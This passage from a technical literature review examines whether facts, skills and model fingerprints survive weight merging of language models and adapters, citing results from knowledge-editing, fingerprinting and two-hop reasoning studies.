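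The results for general ability are also uncertain, because two tables give different scores for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The original model scored 79.6. One table gives 79.0 after editing and 79.4 after merging, so editing would have done almost no damage. The other gives 41.6 and 68.4, so merging would have recovered about 70% of a severe loss. On LogiQA, a reasoning test, the score fell from 37.9 to 24.4 after editing and rose to 33.0 after merging. On CoQA, which asks questions about supplied passages, it fell from 72.6 to 63.6 and then rose to 75.2, above the original.

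Merging thus seems to restore a good part of the model's general ability, though exactly how much is unclear. It also appears to work better than some methods that write facts directly into the weights. When Fu and colleagues applied ZsRE edits one after another, two such methods did poorly: ROME finished with a success rate of 15% and MEMIT with 3%.

### When merging with an earlier checkpoint did not help

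In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of repair after much heavier training and got worse results. They merged each of three 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with the checkpoint it was trained from. One model had continued pretraining on code, and the other two, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, had been trained to reason at length. The researchers tested old knowledge that the later training might have damaged, not new facts that merging might lose.

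Most studies compare average scores before and after training. Harmon and colleagues instead followed each question, counting those that changed from right to wrong and those that changed from wrong to right. They then subtracted the changes that guessing would cause. With k options per question, the expected share that changes from right to wrong by chance is:

(share wrong before ÷ (k − 1)) × share wrong after

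If a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly both before and after training, the correction is (0.40 ÷ 3) × 0.40, or about 5%. Without it, the model would seem to have forgotten about one question in twenty even if its knowledge had not changed.

Merging improved OpenThinker slightly overall, but the OpenThinker3 merge failed badly, often repeating words or phrases without reaching an answer. Its low score does not show which facts it lost, because a model that cannot finish an answer will get the question wrong even if the relevant fact is still in its weights.

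The coding model also got worse overall, but unevenly. The table gives accuracy corrected for guessing. The merges average the two models' weights, and the setting is apparently the base model's share.

| Type of question | Base | Coding model | Merge at 0.2 | Merge at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, law and social science | 74.2 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| General knowledge | 58.4 | 56.4 | 61.6 | 58.2 |
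| Common sense | 60.8 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 65.2 |
| Sport and film | 64.8 | 60.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| Logic | 52.5 | 51.9 | 43.7 | 31.0 |

The base and the coding model scored almost equally well on logic, but one of their merges scored about 40% lower. Scores in humanities, law and social science, which rely more on recalled facts, stayed about the same or improved. We would expect the opposite if merging generally damaged facts before skills. This may be because both models still contain most of what the base learned in pretraining, and averaging does not dilute content that both models share.

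The fall in logic is harder to explain. The models had to write out their reasoning and finish with a letter in a fixed format, so a merge that disrupted either step would lower the score even if the underlying ability remained. Harmon and colleagues had already found that coding models sometimes put their answers inside code. The researchers suggest that merging may have failed because they combined only two checkpoints, or because training had moved the weights too far apart.

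The distance between the models probably explains much of the difference from the results of Fu and colleagues, who changed part of one layer. Heavy training across the whole network makes the midpoint between two models more likely to work badly. Distance alone does not determine the result, however, because Ueda and colleagues improved a mathematics specialist by merging it with its base after continued pretraining. *MergeBench* also found that small merge weights preserved more of the base model's general ability.

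### What domain scores reveal about facts

A domain score can show whether a merged model is useful and whether merging has broken it. It can also put an upper limit on the damage to whatever the test requires. But it usually cannot show whether a particular fact from the training text survived.

Averages can also hide facts that a model loses while it gains others. When continued pretraining turned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into a coding model, its corrected accuracy fell only from 60.4 to 57.6. Harmon and colleagues counted individual questions and found that the model had forgotten the answers to 7.6% and gained the answers to 6.2%. Similarly, a merged model could match a finance specialist's score despite losing some company facts if it calculated more accurately.

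Even a domain test made entirely of factual questions would differ from a test of document adapters. A large financial corpus repeats important facts in many documents, and the base model has probably seen some of those facts before, while a document adapter may hold a detail that appears only once. Domain merges also usually combine two or three models, often with merge weights near 1, so they dilute each update much less than averaging many adapters does.

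The edited facts are the best evidence here that injected knowledge can survive a merge, because Fu and colleagues tested the same associations before and after merging. But their merges contained only one set of edits. The Japanese finance model did combine a knowledge update with a skill update, but its exams couldn't show whether the new facts survived, because they had too few questions and overlapped too much with what instruction tuning improved.

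## Memorised associations designed to survive merging

The edited facts survived well, but Fu and colleagues merged the edited model only with the original, so no other training could interfere with them. Research on model fingerprints tests whether memorised associations survive merging with other specialist models. A fingerprint is a secret prompt paired with a secret response. A developer trains a model to give the response, publishes the model, and can later send the prompt to a suspected copy to prove where it came from. If the copy is a merge, this works only if the merge preserved the pair.

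A fingerprint resembles an injected fact because it pairs a prompt with a response that the base model does not already associate with it. One widely tested scheme, the instructional fingerprint, trains a model to answer jumbles of unrelated words with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". If such pairs survive a merge, then merging does not always erase associations found in only one of the models.

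### A fingerprint and a skill in the same merge

Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, put an instructional fingerprint into Llama-2-7B-Chat. They merged it with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model with the same base, using two weights that always added up to 1. They then tested the merged model on eight secret prompts and counted how many of 50 harmful requests it refused. Before merging, the fingerprinted chat model refused 74% and WizardMath refused 22%.

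| Merge weight of the chat model | Fingerprint, task arithmetic | Refusals, task arithmetic | Fingerprint, TIES | Refusals, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 of 8 | 12% | 4 of 8 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0 of 8 | 22% | 8 of 8 | 48% |
| 0.4 | 3 of 8 | 30% | 8 of 8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 of 8 | 28% | 8 of 8 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 8 of 8 | 50% | 8 of 8 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 8 of 8 | 66% | 8 of 8 | 64% |

With task arithmetic at equal weights, six of the eight prompts still produced the memorised answer, while the refusal rate was only six points above WizardMath's. In this merge, an arbitrary association survived better than a skill from the same model. The comparison is rough because the eight prompts share one answer, so they are closer to one association than eight, and because Cong and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

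These merges dilute the fingerprint much less than a merge of many documents would. Only the lowest weight in the table, 0.1, matches an average of ten models, and no prompt worked with task arithmetic at that weight. TIES probably did better at low weights because it averages only over the models that changed an entry.

Cong and colleagues also tested a watermark that makes a model reply to everything with one fixed sentence. When they merged models at equal weights with task arithmetic, the merged model never produced that sentence. This behaviour, which only one of the original models had, therefore survived less well than the fingerprint. The update may have been too small to survive, since the watermark's training allows only changes that disappear when the weights are rounded to 8-bit numbers.

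### Training against a simulated merge

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, designed a fingerprint specifically to survive merging. The developer cannot know which models someone will later merge with the fingerprinted one, so the method uses the base model as a stand-in for them:

simulated merge = base weights + 0.1 × update

The method first searches for a prompt, a meaningless string of about 174 characters, that already makes the chosen response fairly likely. The search stops if the base model's probability of giving the response reaches roughly 3%, because the fingerprint must not work on unrelated models. The method then adjusts the developer's model until the simulated merge gives the response. This takes 18 training steps and changes scores on ordinary tasks by less than half a point on average.

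By the earlier logit argument, a response that wins at a merge weight of 0.1 needs a training gain at least ten times the base model's deficit. Ordinary training usually stops once the specialist answers correctly, which requires a much smaller gain.

Yamabe and colleagues put this fingerprint into WizardMath and merged the model with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The merged model gave the secret response every time, even at a merge weight of 0.1. When WizardMath carried an instructional fingerprint instead, the merged model gave the secret response 8% of the time at equal weights with task arithmetic, and never at a weight of 0.3.

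The durable fingerprint also survived larger merges. When three models were merged at equal weights and two of them carried different fingerprints, both fingerprints worked every time. A fingerprint still worked after seven models were merged equally with task arithmetic, but with TIES it disappeared when the seventh model was added. That model, Swallow-7B, had continued pretraining on Japanese, so its update may have been large enough to override the fingerprint's changes.

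Survival also depended on the type of response. At equal weights, single words and two-digit numbers always survived, ten-word sentences survived 66% of the time and 20-digit numbers 53%, while random five-character strings never appeared. Yamabe and colleagues attribute these differences to how likely the model was to produce each response before training, which fits the role of prior familiarity in the PopQA results. But they do not report success rates before merging for these responses, so the model may never have learned the random strings.

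### Why ordinary fingerprints give conflicting results

Cong and colleagues concluded that instructional fingerprints survive merging, while Yamabe and colleagues concluded that they mostly do not. The model that carries the fingerprint explains much of the disagreement. Yamabe and colleagues tested the same scheme in both WizardMath and the chat model, merging each with the other. The table shows how often the merged model gave the secret response:

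| Merge weight of the fingerprinted model | In WizardMath, task arithmetic | In the chat model, task arithmetic | In WizardMath, TIES | In the chat model, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 15% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 96% | 14% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With task arithmetic, the two hosts gave similar results. With TIES at equal weights, the fingerprint almost always worked in the chat model but never in WizardMath. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the chat model's abilities generally survive merging better and that the fingerprint shares this advantage. Another possibility is that the chat model's update is larger and so determines the sign of more weights in TIES, but they do not report update sizes.

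Merging two Mistral models gave a similar result. Even the durable fingerprint failed in most TIES merges when it was embedded in Abel, a mathematics model, though it always worked when embedded in Shisa, a Japanese model. The merges that lost Abel's fingerprint also scored low on mathematics, while the Japanese scores fell less. A memorised association and a skill can therefore disappear together when a merge suppresses the model that had both.

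*CTCC* (2025) also found that instructional fingerprints survived task arithmetic fairly well but failed with TIES. It fingerprinted plain Llama 2, so the update contained only the fingerprint, and merged the result with WizardMath. *KinGuard* (2026) also merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 with WizardMath and found that instructional fingerprints faded rapidly. Among these Llama 2 merges, the favourable TIES results come from fingerprints in the chat model. Results for Mistral-based models also depended on which model carried the fingerprint. With TIES alone, Yamabe and colleagues found that an instructional fingerprint in Shisa worked at least 87% of the time at every weight tested, while one in Abel never worked.

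### Ordinary prompts and many pairs

A fingerprint with an ordinary sentence as its prompt is closer to a fact. *CTCC* tested one such scheme, HashChain, which pairs ten natural questions with unrelated answers. Nine of the ten worked before merging, but the fingerprint was ineffective afterwards, even when its model had 80% of the merge weight. *DNF* (2026) found that HashChain on Mistral had largely vanished by a weight of 0.5 with task arithmetic and 0.6 with TIES. Fingerprints with rare words in the prompt survived much better in the Mistral tests. *DNF* attributes this to rare words having less to do with the model's general behaviour, which fits the associative-memory picture.

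Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, also used ordinary sentences, but their pairs survived much better. They stored 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, each linking the start of a sentence to a one-word continuation. They chose continuations that were sensible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% before training. About 99% of the pairs worked before merging.

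They merged the fingerprinted model with its own base, which tests dilution alone, and with the instruction-trained version of that base, which adds another update. The table shows the percentage of pairs that survived weight averaging:

| Merge weight of the fingerprinted model | Merged with the base model | Merged with the instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 0.8 | 94.1 | 92.1 |
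| 0.7 | 89.8 | 86.2 |
| 0.5 | 74.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

This is the clearest separation of dilution from interference for memorised associations. At a merge weight of 0.5, dilution caused a loss of about 25 percentage points, and the other update caused a further loss of 13. At 0.2, dilution alone removed nearly everything, and the other update made little further difference. Each model gets a weight of 0.2 in an average of five, and the Amazon document merges also lost nearly all of their gain at about five adapters.

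Nasery's pairs and HashChain's both used natural prompts, so the plausibility of the answers may explain why one set survived at a weight of 0.8 and the other did not, though the base models and training methods also differed. Nasery and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a test of further training rather than merging. After the model had trained on other data, 97% of pairs with plausible answers still worked, compared with 40% of pairs with random ones.

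*CTCC* proposes a fingerprint based on a rule instead of a list of pairs. The model gives its secret response when a user contradicts an earlier statement, for example by saying they dislike drinking water and later that they drank three bottles. The rule also works on contradictions absent from the training data, so it is closer to a skill than to a fact. The fingerprint survived merging better than HashChain and the instructional fingerprint. But this is not a fair test of rules against facts, because CTCC's training set had about 2,000 conversations and only one secret response, while HashChain's had ten pairs with different answers.

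Newer schemes reportedly survive merging even better. *KinGuard* trains the fingerprint as knowledge instead of as trigger-and-response pairs, and reports success near 100% across four merge methods and all the merge weights it tried. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports perfect success in three model families at a merge weight of 0.4. Its fingerprint uses an error-correcting code, which can recover a complete message when some of the responses are wrong, so perfect success does not require every association to survive. A document bank could not rely on such a code, because a correct answer about one fact does not help recover another.

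### Factual edits in separate parts of a weight matrix

Another way to protect associations is to store them in different weights, so that merging averages less. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this to factual corrections. It copies one weight matrix from a late layer of the model and makes all the edits in the copy, called the side memory. For each question, a router measures how much the edits would change the layer's output, and uses the copy if the change is large enough and the original otherwise.

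The method splits the edits into groups, two by default. For each group, it starts from a fresh copy of the matrix and trains only a random 20% of the weights. On average, two of these selections share 4% of the matrix's weights. TIES then merges the copies into one side memory. Since most changed weights belong to only one group, TIES can keep their changes at full size.

In a test with 100 edits in two groups, TIES kept 85% of the edits and plain averaging kept 63%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting signs in the shared weights. Dilution is at least as plausible, because plain averaging halves every change that only one group made, and the large majority of changes are of this kind.

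The table gives accuracy in per cent on questions from ZsRE, both as worded in the edit and rephrased:

| Number of edits | Llama-2-7B, edited question | Llama-2-7B, rephrased | Mistral-7B, edited question | Mistral-7B, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 97 |
| 10 | 94 | 88 | 92 | 89 |
| 100 | 90 | 81 | 87 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 72 | 70 | 67 |

Before editing, the Llama model scored 36 and the Mistral model 39. At 1,000 edits, Llama therefore kept about two thirds of the improvement seen with a single edit, and Mistral just over half. Some of this loss probably comes from making hundreds of edits in sequence within each group rather than from the merge. Answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, mainly because the router sent them through the original matrix.

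Splitting the edits among more groups made recall worse. With 1,000 edits and no shared weights, accuracy fell from 76% with two groups to 64% with five. Since dilution should be small here and the groups changed different weights, they probably interfered through the layer's output, to which all the weights contribute. Allowing some overlap raised accuracy with five groups to 73%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors that help the groups work together.

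After 3,000 edits, a single side memory updated through repeated merging answered about 57% of edited and rephrased questions correctly. Keeping several side memories and choosing one per question raised this only to about 60%, because the router chose the right memory only about 60% of the time. Perfect routing would have raised the score to about 73%. As in the PaperQA tests, merging loses some recall but avoids the risk of using the wrong store.

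### Why ordinary facts are harder to preserve

A model has to recall an ordinary fact in response to questions worded in many different ways. The fingerprint that Yamabe and colleagues designed works only if more than 80% of the characters in the prompt are correct, so training can concentrate on one exact input. The edits in WISE had to work for rephrased questions, and they faded more as their number grew.

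Varied repetition also helps. Wang and colleagues trained each edit with ten random openings before the question, and leaving them out lowered recall of 1,000 edits by 15 points. A document may state a fact only once, but a developer can generate many questions about it.

Fingerprints also have few competing associations. In most of these merges, the other models had learned nothing about the secret prompt or anything like it, but adapters for several company reports would each give a different answer to similar questions about revenue. The 1,024 pairs that Nasery and colleagues stored do not reproduce this competition, because one model learned them together and training could correct any conflicts.

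The earlier arithmetic suggests a problem with training document adapters against a simulated merge. Suppose each of ten adapters is trained to work at a merge weight of 0.1. Each would then need to change the model's output about ten times as much as usual, both for its own facts and for the shared habit of answering briefly. Averaging the ten would return the facts to their normal strength but leave the shared habit ten times too strong, just as summing ten ordinary adapters would. A fingerprint avoids this because only one model in the merge has the exaggerated update. For document adapters, the simulated merge would probably have to include other adapters' updates so that training could account for the shared habit.

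## Whether merged facts can be reasoned with

Nearly all tests so far have measured whether a merged model can recall one stored association at a time. A bank of document adapters would be more useful if the model could also reason with the stored facts. It might need to combine two facts from different adapters, as in the earlier example of an employee, her firm and the firm's city, or apply a skill from one update to facts from another. Attempts to combine facts have mostly failed, while adding a skill to newly learned facts has worked fairly well.

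### Why adding two updates does not chain two facts

In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of facts about married couples. One adapter learns that Narik's spouse is Frosk, another learns that Frosk lives in Zint, and the merged model is tested on where Narik's spouse lives. Answering takes two lookups, because the question doesn't mention Frosk.

They proved that, in a very simple transformer with one layer and one attention head, adding the two updates does not produce this behaviour. The head, which passes information between words, gives every earlier word equal weight. The network is extremely wide, and training changes only its final matrix, which turns internal activity into an answer. Each adapter makes the smallest rank-one change that corrects a single fact.

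Under these assumptions, each update has the associative-memory form described earlier. Its key is the internal activity that the one-step prompt produces:

update = (new answer − old answer) × keyᵀ ÷ (length of key)²

The update also affects other prompts whose activity overlaps with the key. The prompt "Narik, spouse, home" overlaps with the first adapter's key because both contain "Narik", and with the second's because both contain "home". The two updates therefore push the output towards both Frosk and Zint, which produces a mixture.

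A mixture could still rank Zint first, and Chen and colleagues accept that a larger weight on the second adapter would make a particular answer correct. The problem is clearer if the second adapter also stores that Dabix lives in Zilan. The prompt mentions neither Frosk nor Dabix, so it overlaps equally with the keys for both, and the update raises the scores of Zint and Zilan by the same amount. To rank Zint above Zilan, the model would have to retrieve Frosk and then use that name in a second lookup, but a one-layer network has no later layer to do the second lookup.

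By the same reasoning, joint training on the single facts would not help this network either, unless the training data included the two-step answers. The theorem is therefore more about the limits of one layer than about a defect of merging. Real language models have dozens of layers, so an early layer could retrieve Frosk and a later one could retrieve Frosk's home. They can also reason in writing (chain of thought). Once the model has written "Narik's spouse is Frosk", it only has to answer a one-step question about Frosk's home.

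### Two adapters tested on two-step questions

To test whether larger models can do this, Chen and colleagues made three datasets, each with 100 sets of a person, a spouse and a place. The first used fictional names and places, the second used fictional names and real places, and the third used real names and places in false combinations, such as Barack Obama being married to Madonna. They trained the adapters on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

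They combined the adapters by plain averaging and with Arrow, which weights each adapter by how well it matches the model's current internal activity. Arrow is closer to choosing an adapter than to merging. For both methods, they prompted the model to reason step by step during testing. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two-step questions for four of the models. The joint columns are for one adapter trained on both sets of single facts.

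| Base model | Fictional, averaged | Fictional, Arrow | Fictional, joint | Real, averaged | Real, Arrow | Real, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The two adapters together scored below 10% on every dataset and model. In a separate test on an older Llama model, TIES scored 3.8%. Concatenating the adapters with fitted weights scored 21%, but the fitting used half of the two-step questions. Since joint training never scored above 11%, merging can't be the only cause of the failure.

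The merged models may also have forgotten the single facts they needed to chain. Chen and colleagues do not report single-fact accuracy after merging, but another of their experiments checks this indirectly. They trained a third adapter directly on the two-step answers, so that each answer was a single association, and it scored 100% alone. When they averaged it with the other two adapters, accuracy fell to between 2% and 41% with fictional names and places, and between 11% and 57% with real ones. Arrow did much better, at 19% to 97% with fictional ones and 74% to 100% with real ones.

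Averaging lost most of an association that needed no chaining, so poor recall probably explains part of its failure on two-step questions. The loss may be larger than necessary because Chen and colleagues' formula for averaging has the LoRA scale error described earlier, though their code may not have it. The step-by-step prompts, which did not match the third adapter's training, may also have lowered its score.

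### Adding worked examples to the training

Chen and colleagues then added two-step examples to the adapters' training. Each example contained a question about where a fictional person's spouse lived, followed by both lookups and then the answer. The test questions were about real people. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models.

| Examples added to training | Arrow | Averaging |
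|---|---|---|
| None | 1–9% | 3–8% |
| Single facts and worked two-step examples, in both adapters | 74–95% | 2–15% |
| The same, without the written steps | 1–12% | 1–7% |
| With written steps, in the spouse adapter only | 9–13% | 2–6% |
| With written steps, in the home adapter only | 11–35% | 2–7% |
| Worked two-step examples without the single facts, in both | 40–87% | 3–12% |
| Worked examples chaining other pairs of relations, in both | 43–92% | 2–8% |

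The results for Arrow show that the adapters had stored the facts in a usable form. The model lacked the procedure for combining them, which it could learn from examples about other people and even from examples with other pairs of relations. When Chen and colleagues reversed the roles, testing fictional names after worked examples with real ones, Arrow scored only 5% to 65%. Familiar names seem to help, as prior familiarity did in the PopQA merges.

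Plain averaging stayed at 15% or below on two-step questions even when both adapters had learned the procedure. Averaging should preserve a procedure that both adapters share, so the averaged model more likely failed because it could no longer recall the facts. Arrow's failures in the same experiment came from a missing procedure instead.

Combining skills was difficult too. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on school mathematics problems and another on versions with an extra condition, then tested both together on versions with two extra conditions. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 68% of these without adapters, 34% with the adapters averaged and 27% with Arrow. The adapters were trained on solutions in ordinary language, while the base model was also designed to solve problems by writing code, so the adapters may have suppressed a better method.

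In *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (2026), a later version of the study, Chen, Hoang and colleagues add tests on code generation and on history and geography questions. They conclude that combining adapters can succeed when their training sets share solution templates, such as a pattern of reasoning or reusable code.

### The same difficulty without merging

Models that learn both facts in one training run have similar trouble. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about spouses and birthplaces. The training also included two-step questions about some of the people, answered both with and without written steps.

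The models recalled the single facts very well and could answer two-step questions about the remaining people if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. They succeeded more often when one fact came from pretraining or when both appeared in the same training document. Neither condition applies to two new facts in separate document adapters.

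One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. If a model stores the spouse in a late layer and the birthplace in an early one, it retrieves the spouse too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the facts for the first lookup into Llama's early layers and those for the second into later ones. Accuracy without written steps did not improve, so storing the facts in the right order is not enough.

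In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used fine-tuning to change facts that models had already learned, such as a person's citizenship, and then asked two-step questions, such as who leads that person's country. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions. With the original facts, they had correctly answered just over half.

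The second lookup gets the country from the model's internal activity, starting in the middle layers. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output the new country, but its activity in those layers still mostly resembled the activity for the old country. Shi replaced it with the activity the unedited model produces when it processes the new country's name. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method. Training the model to produce that activity on its own raised its overall two-step accuracy to 71%, compared with 54% for its original facts.

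A deep model can perform a second lookup, which the one-layer theorem does not cover, but these results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may not put a new fact where that lookup can use it. Shi did not merge any adapters, so it is unknown whether facts trained this way would remain usable after averaging.

The new fact's position in the chain also matters. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that had already learned to chain facts could use a new fact in the first lookup but not in the second. Pretraining alone does little to help models chain facts when they must answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that this ability only began to appear in its largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

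There is little direct evidence from merged document adapters. Pulici and colleagues planned a two-step test with their film adapters, but every condition scored near zero, so the test could not measure how well the models combined facts. *MergePRAG* merges adapters trained on separate passages and reports better results on multi-step questions than earlier methods that store passages in weights. Better recall of single facts could produce this gain without any improvement in combining them, and the same applies to the gains on long-document questions answered with merged adapters.

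### Adding a skill to newly learned facts

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, merged a skill with facts instead. Their method, PaST, starts by training a copy of the base model on some source documents. That copy then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers questions without seeing the documents and receives a reward for correct answers. The change made by reinforcement learning is the skill update. Tang and colleagues add it to another copy of the base model that has trained on new documents:

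final weights = weights trained on new documents + λ × (source weights after reinforcement learning − source weights before it)

They set λ to 1 throughout, so the document update and the skill update both keep their full size, without dilution, as in the finance model built by adding an instruction-tuning update.

Tang and colleagues repeated the source training with a second set of documents to make the skill less dependent on particular ones. They added the first skill update before starting reinforcement learning in the second round. Two rounds with 50 documents each gave a score of 56.9 on SQuAD, compared with 49.9 for one round with 100 documents.

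The tests of PaST used Qwen2.5-7B models. For SQuAD and LooGLE, the model answered questions without seeing the source documents, which average more than 21,000 tokens in LooGLE. In ToolBench, the model had to use software tools when the prompt gave only their names. The skill update for this test came from film-related tools, and the test covered 20 other categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks. Document training includes practice text or questions generated from the documents.

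| Test | Base model | Document training | With skill update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 32.7 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| SQuAD, 200 passages | 32.7 | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages | 29.0 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| LooGLE, 50 documents | Not reported | 30.1 | 38.1 |
| ToolBench, 20 categories | Not reported | 21.9 | 32.2 |

The skill update improved every score and helped in all 20 tool categories. Merging it in after document training worked better than adding it before, apparently because further training damaged the skill. On ten LooGLE documents, document training alone scored 32.9, adding the skill first scored 36.5, and adding it afterwards scored 44.6. Reinforcement learning on the new documents did slightly better, at 46.2, but took 91 minutes per document.

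Tang and colleagues attribute the success to the angle between the updates. The mean cosine between document and skill updates was about −0.002 on all three benchmarks, compared with 0.031 between two document updates and 0.026 between two skill updates. They derive from this that the two kinds should rarely interfere, but the derivation assumes that a layer's inputs vary about equally in every direction. The earlier example with three weights shows how this can fail.

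The angle also doesn't fully explain why the facts survived. The document adapters in *Mostly Reading* were nearly perpendicular too, yet averaging many of them lost most of the gain in factual recall. A more likely reason is that PaST adds only two updates, both at full size. The skill update may also be small, since reinforcement learning on SQuAD used a much lower learning rate than document training.

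It is less certain that the skill update helped the model use the new facts in particular. On single passages, document training added 7.0 points to the base model's score and the skill update added another 17.2. Some of those 17.2 points could come from using knowledge from pretraining better. Some could also come from writing answers that the grader tends to accept, since GPT-4.1 both gave the rewards and marked the test. Applying the skill update to a base model that had not trained on the documents would separate these explanations, but Tang and colleagues do not report that result.

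One of their examples does suggest that the skill update helped the model use a passage. When asked what generally does not allow citizens to sue other citizens, the document-trained model gave a general answer about legal liability. With the skill update, it named EU directives, as the passage did, and gave related details.

### What a low closed-book score means

The results of PaST and the spouse experiments are compatible because the two tasks require different things of a merge. In the spouse experiments, each adapter holds one of the two facts, and the model has to use the answer to the first lookup in the second. In PaST, one update holds all the new facts, and the other improves how the model answers questions in general. The skill can therefore work with facts that were absent from its training, as the procedure in Chen and colleagues' worked examples did. PaST does not test whether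 a model can chain facts from separately trained updates.

In both studies, some low closed-book scores may not reflect lost knowledge. With Arrow, worked examples about fictional people raised accuracy on real people from below 10% to at least 74%, so the adapters must have been able to store the necessary facts. The skill update in PaST also contained nothing from the new documents, so unless its gains came entirely from pretrained knowledge or from more acceptable answers, the document-trained models had stored more than their scores showed.

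Exact-match scoring can also understate what a model knows. When Pulici and colleagues asked their film adapters for a film's tags, none of the answers exactly matched a correct tag, but 85% contained one.

Dilution and interference are more likely explanations than a missing skill for the losses in merged document adapters. All the adapters in *Mostly Reading* had practised answering questions, and Rakotonirina and colleagues' adapters answered well before merging. But dilution and interference need not remove a fact completely. As in the earlier logit example, a diluted update can raise the correct answer's score without making it the top answer, and a test that checks only the top answer would count that fact as entirely lost.
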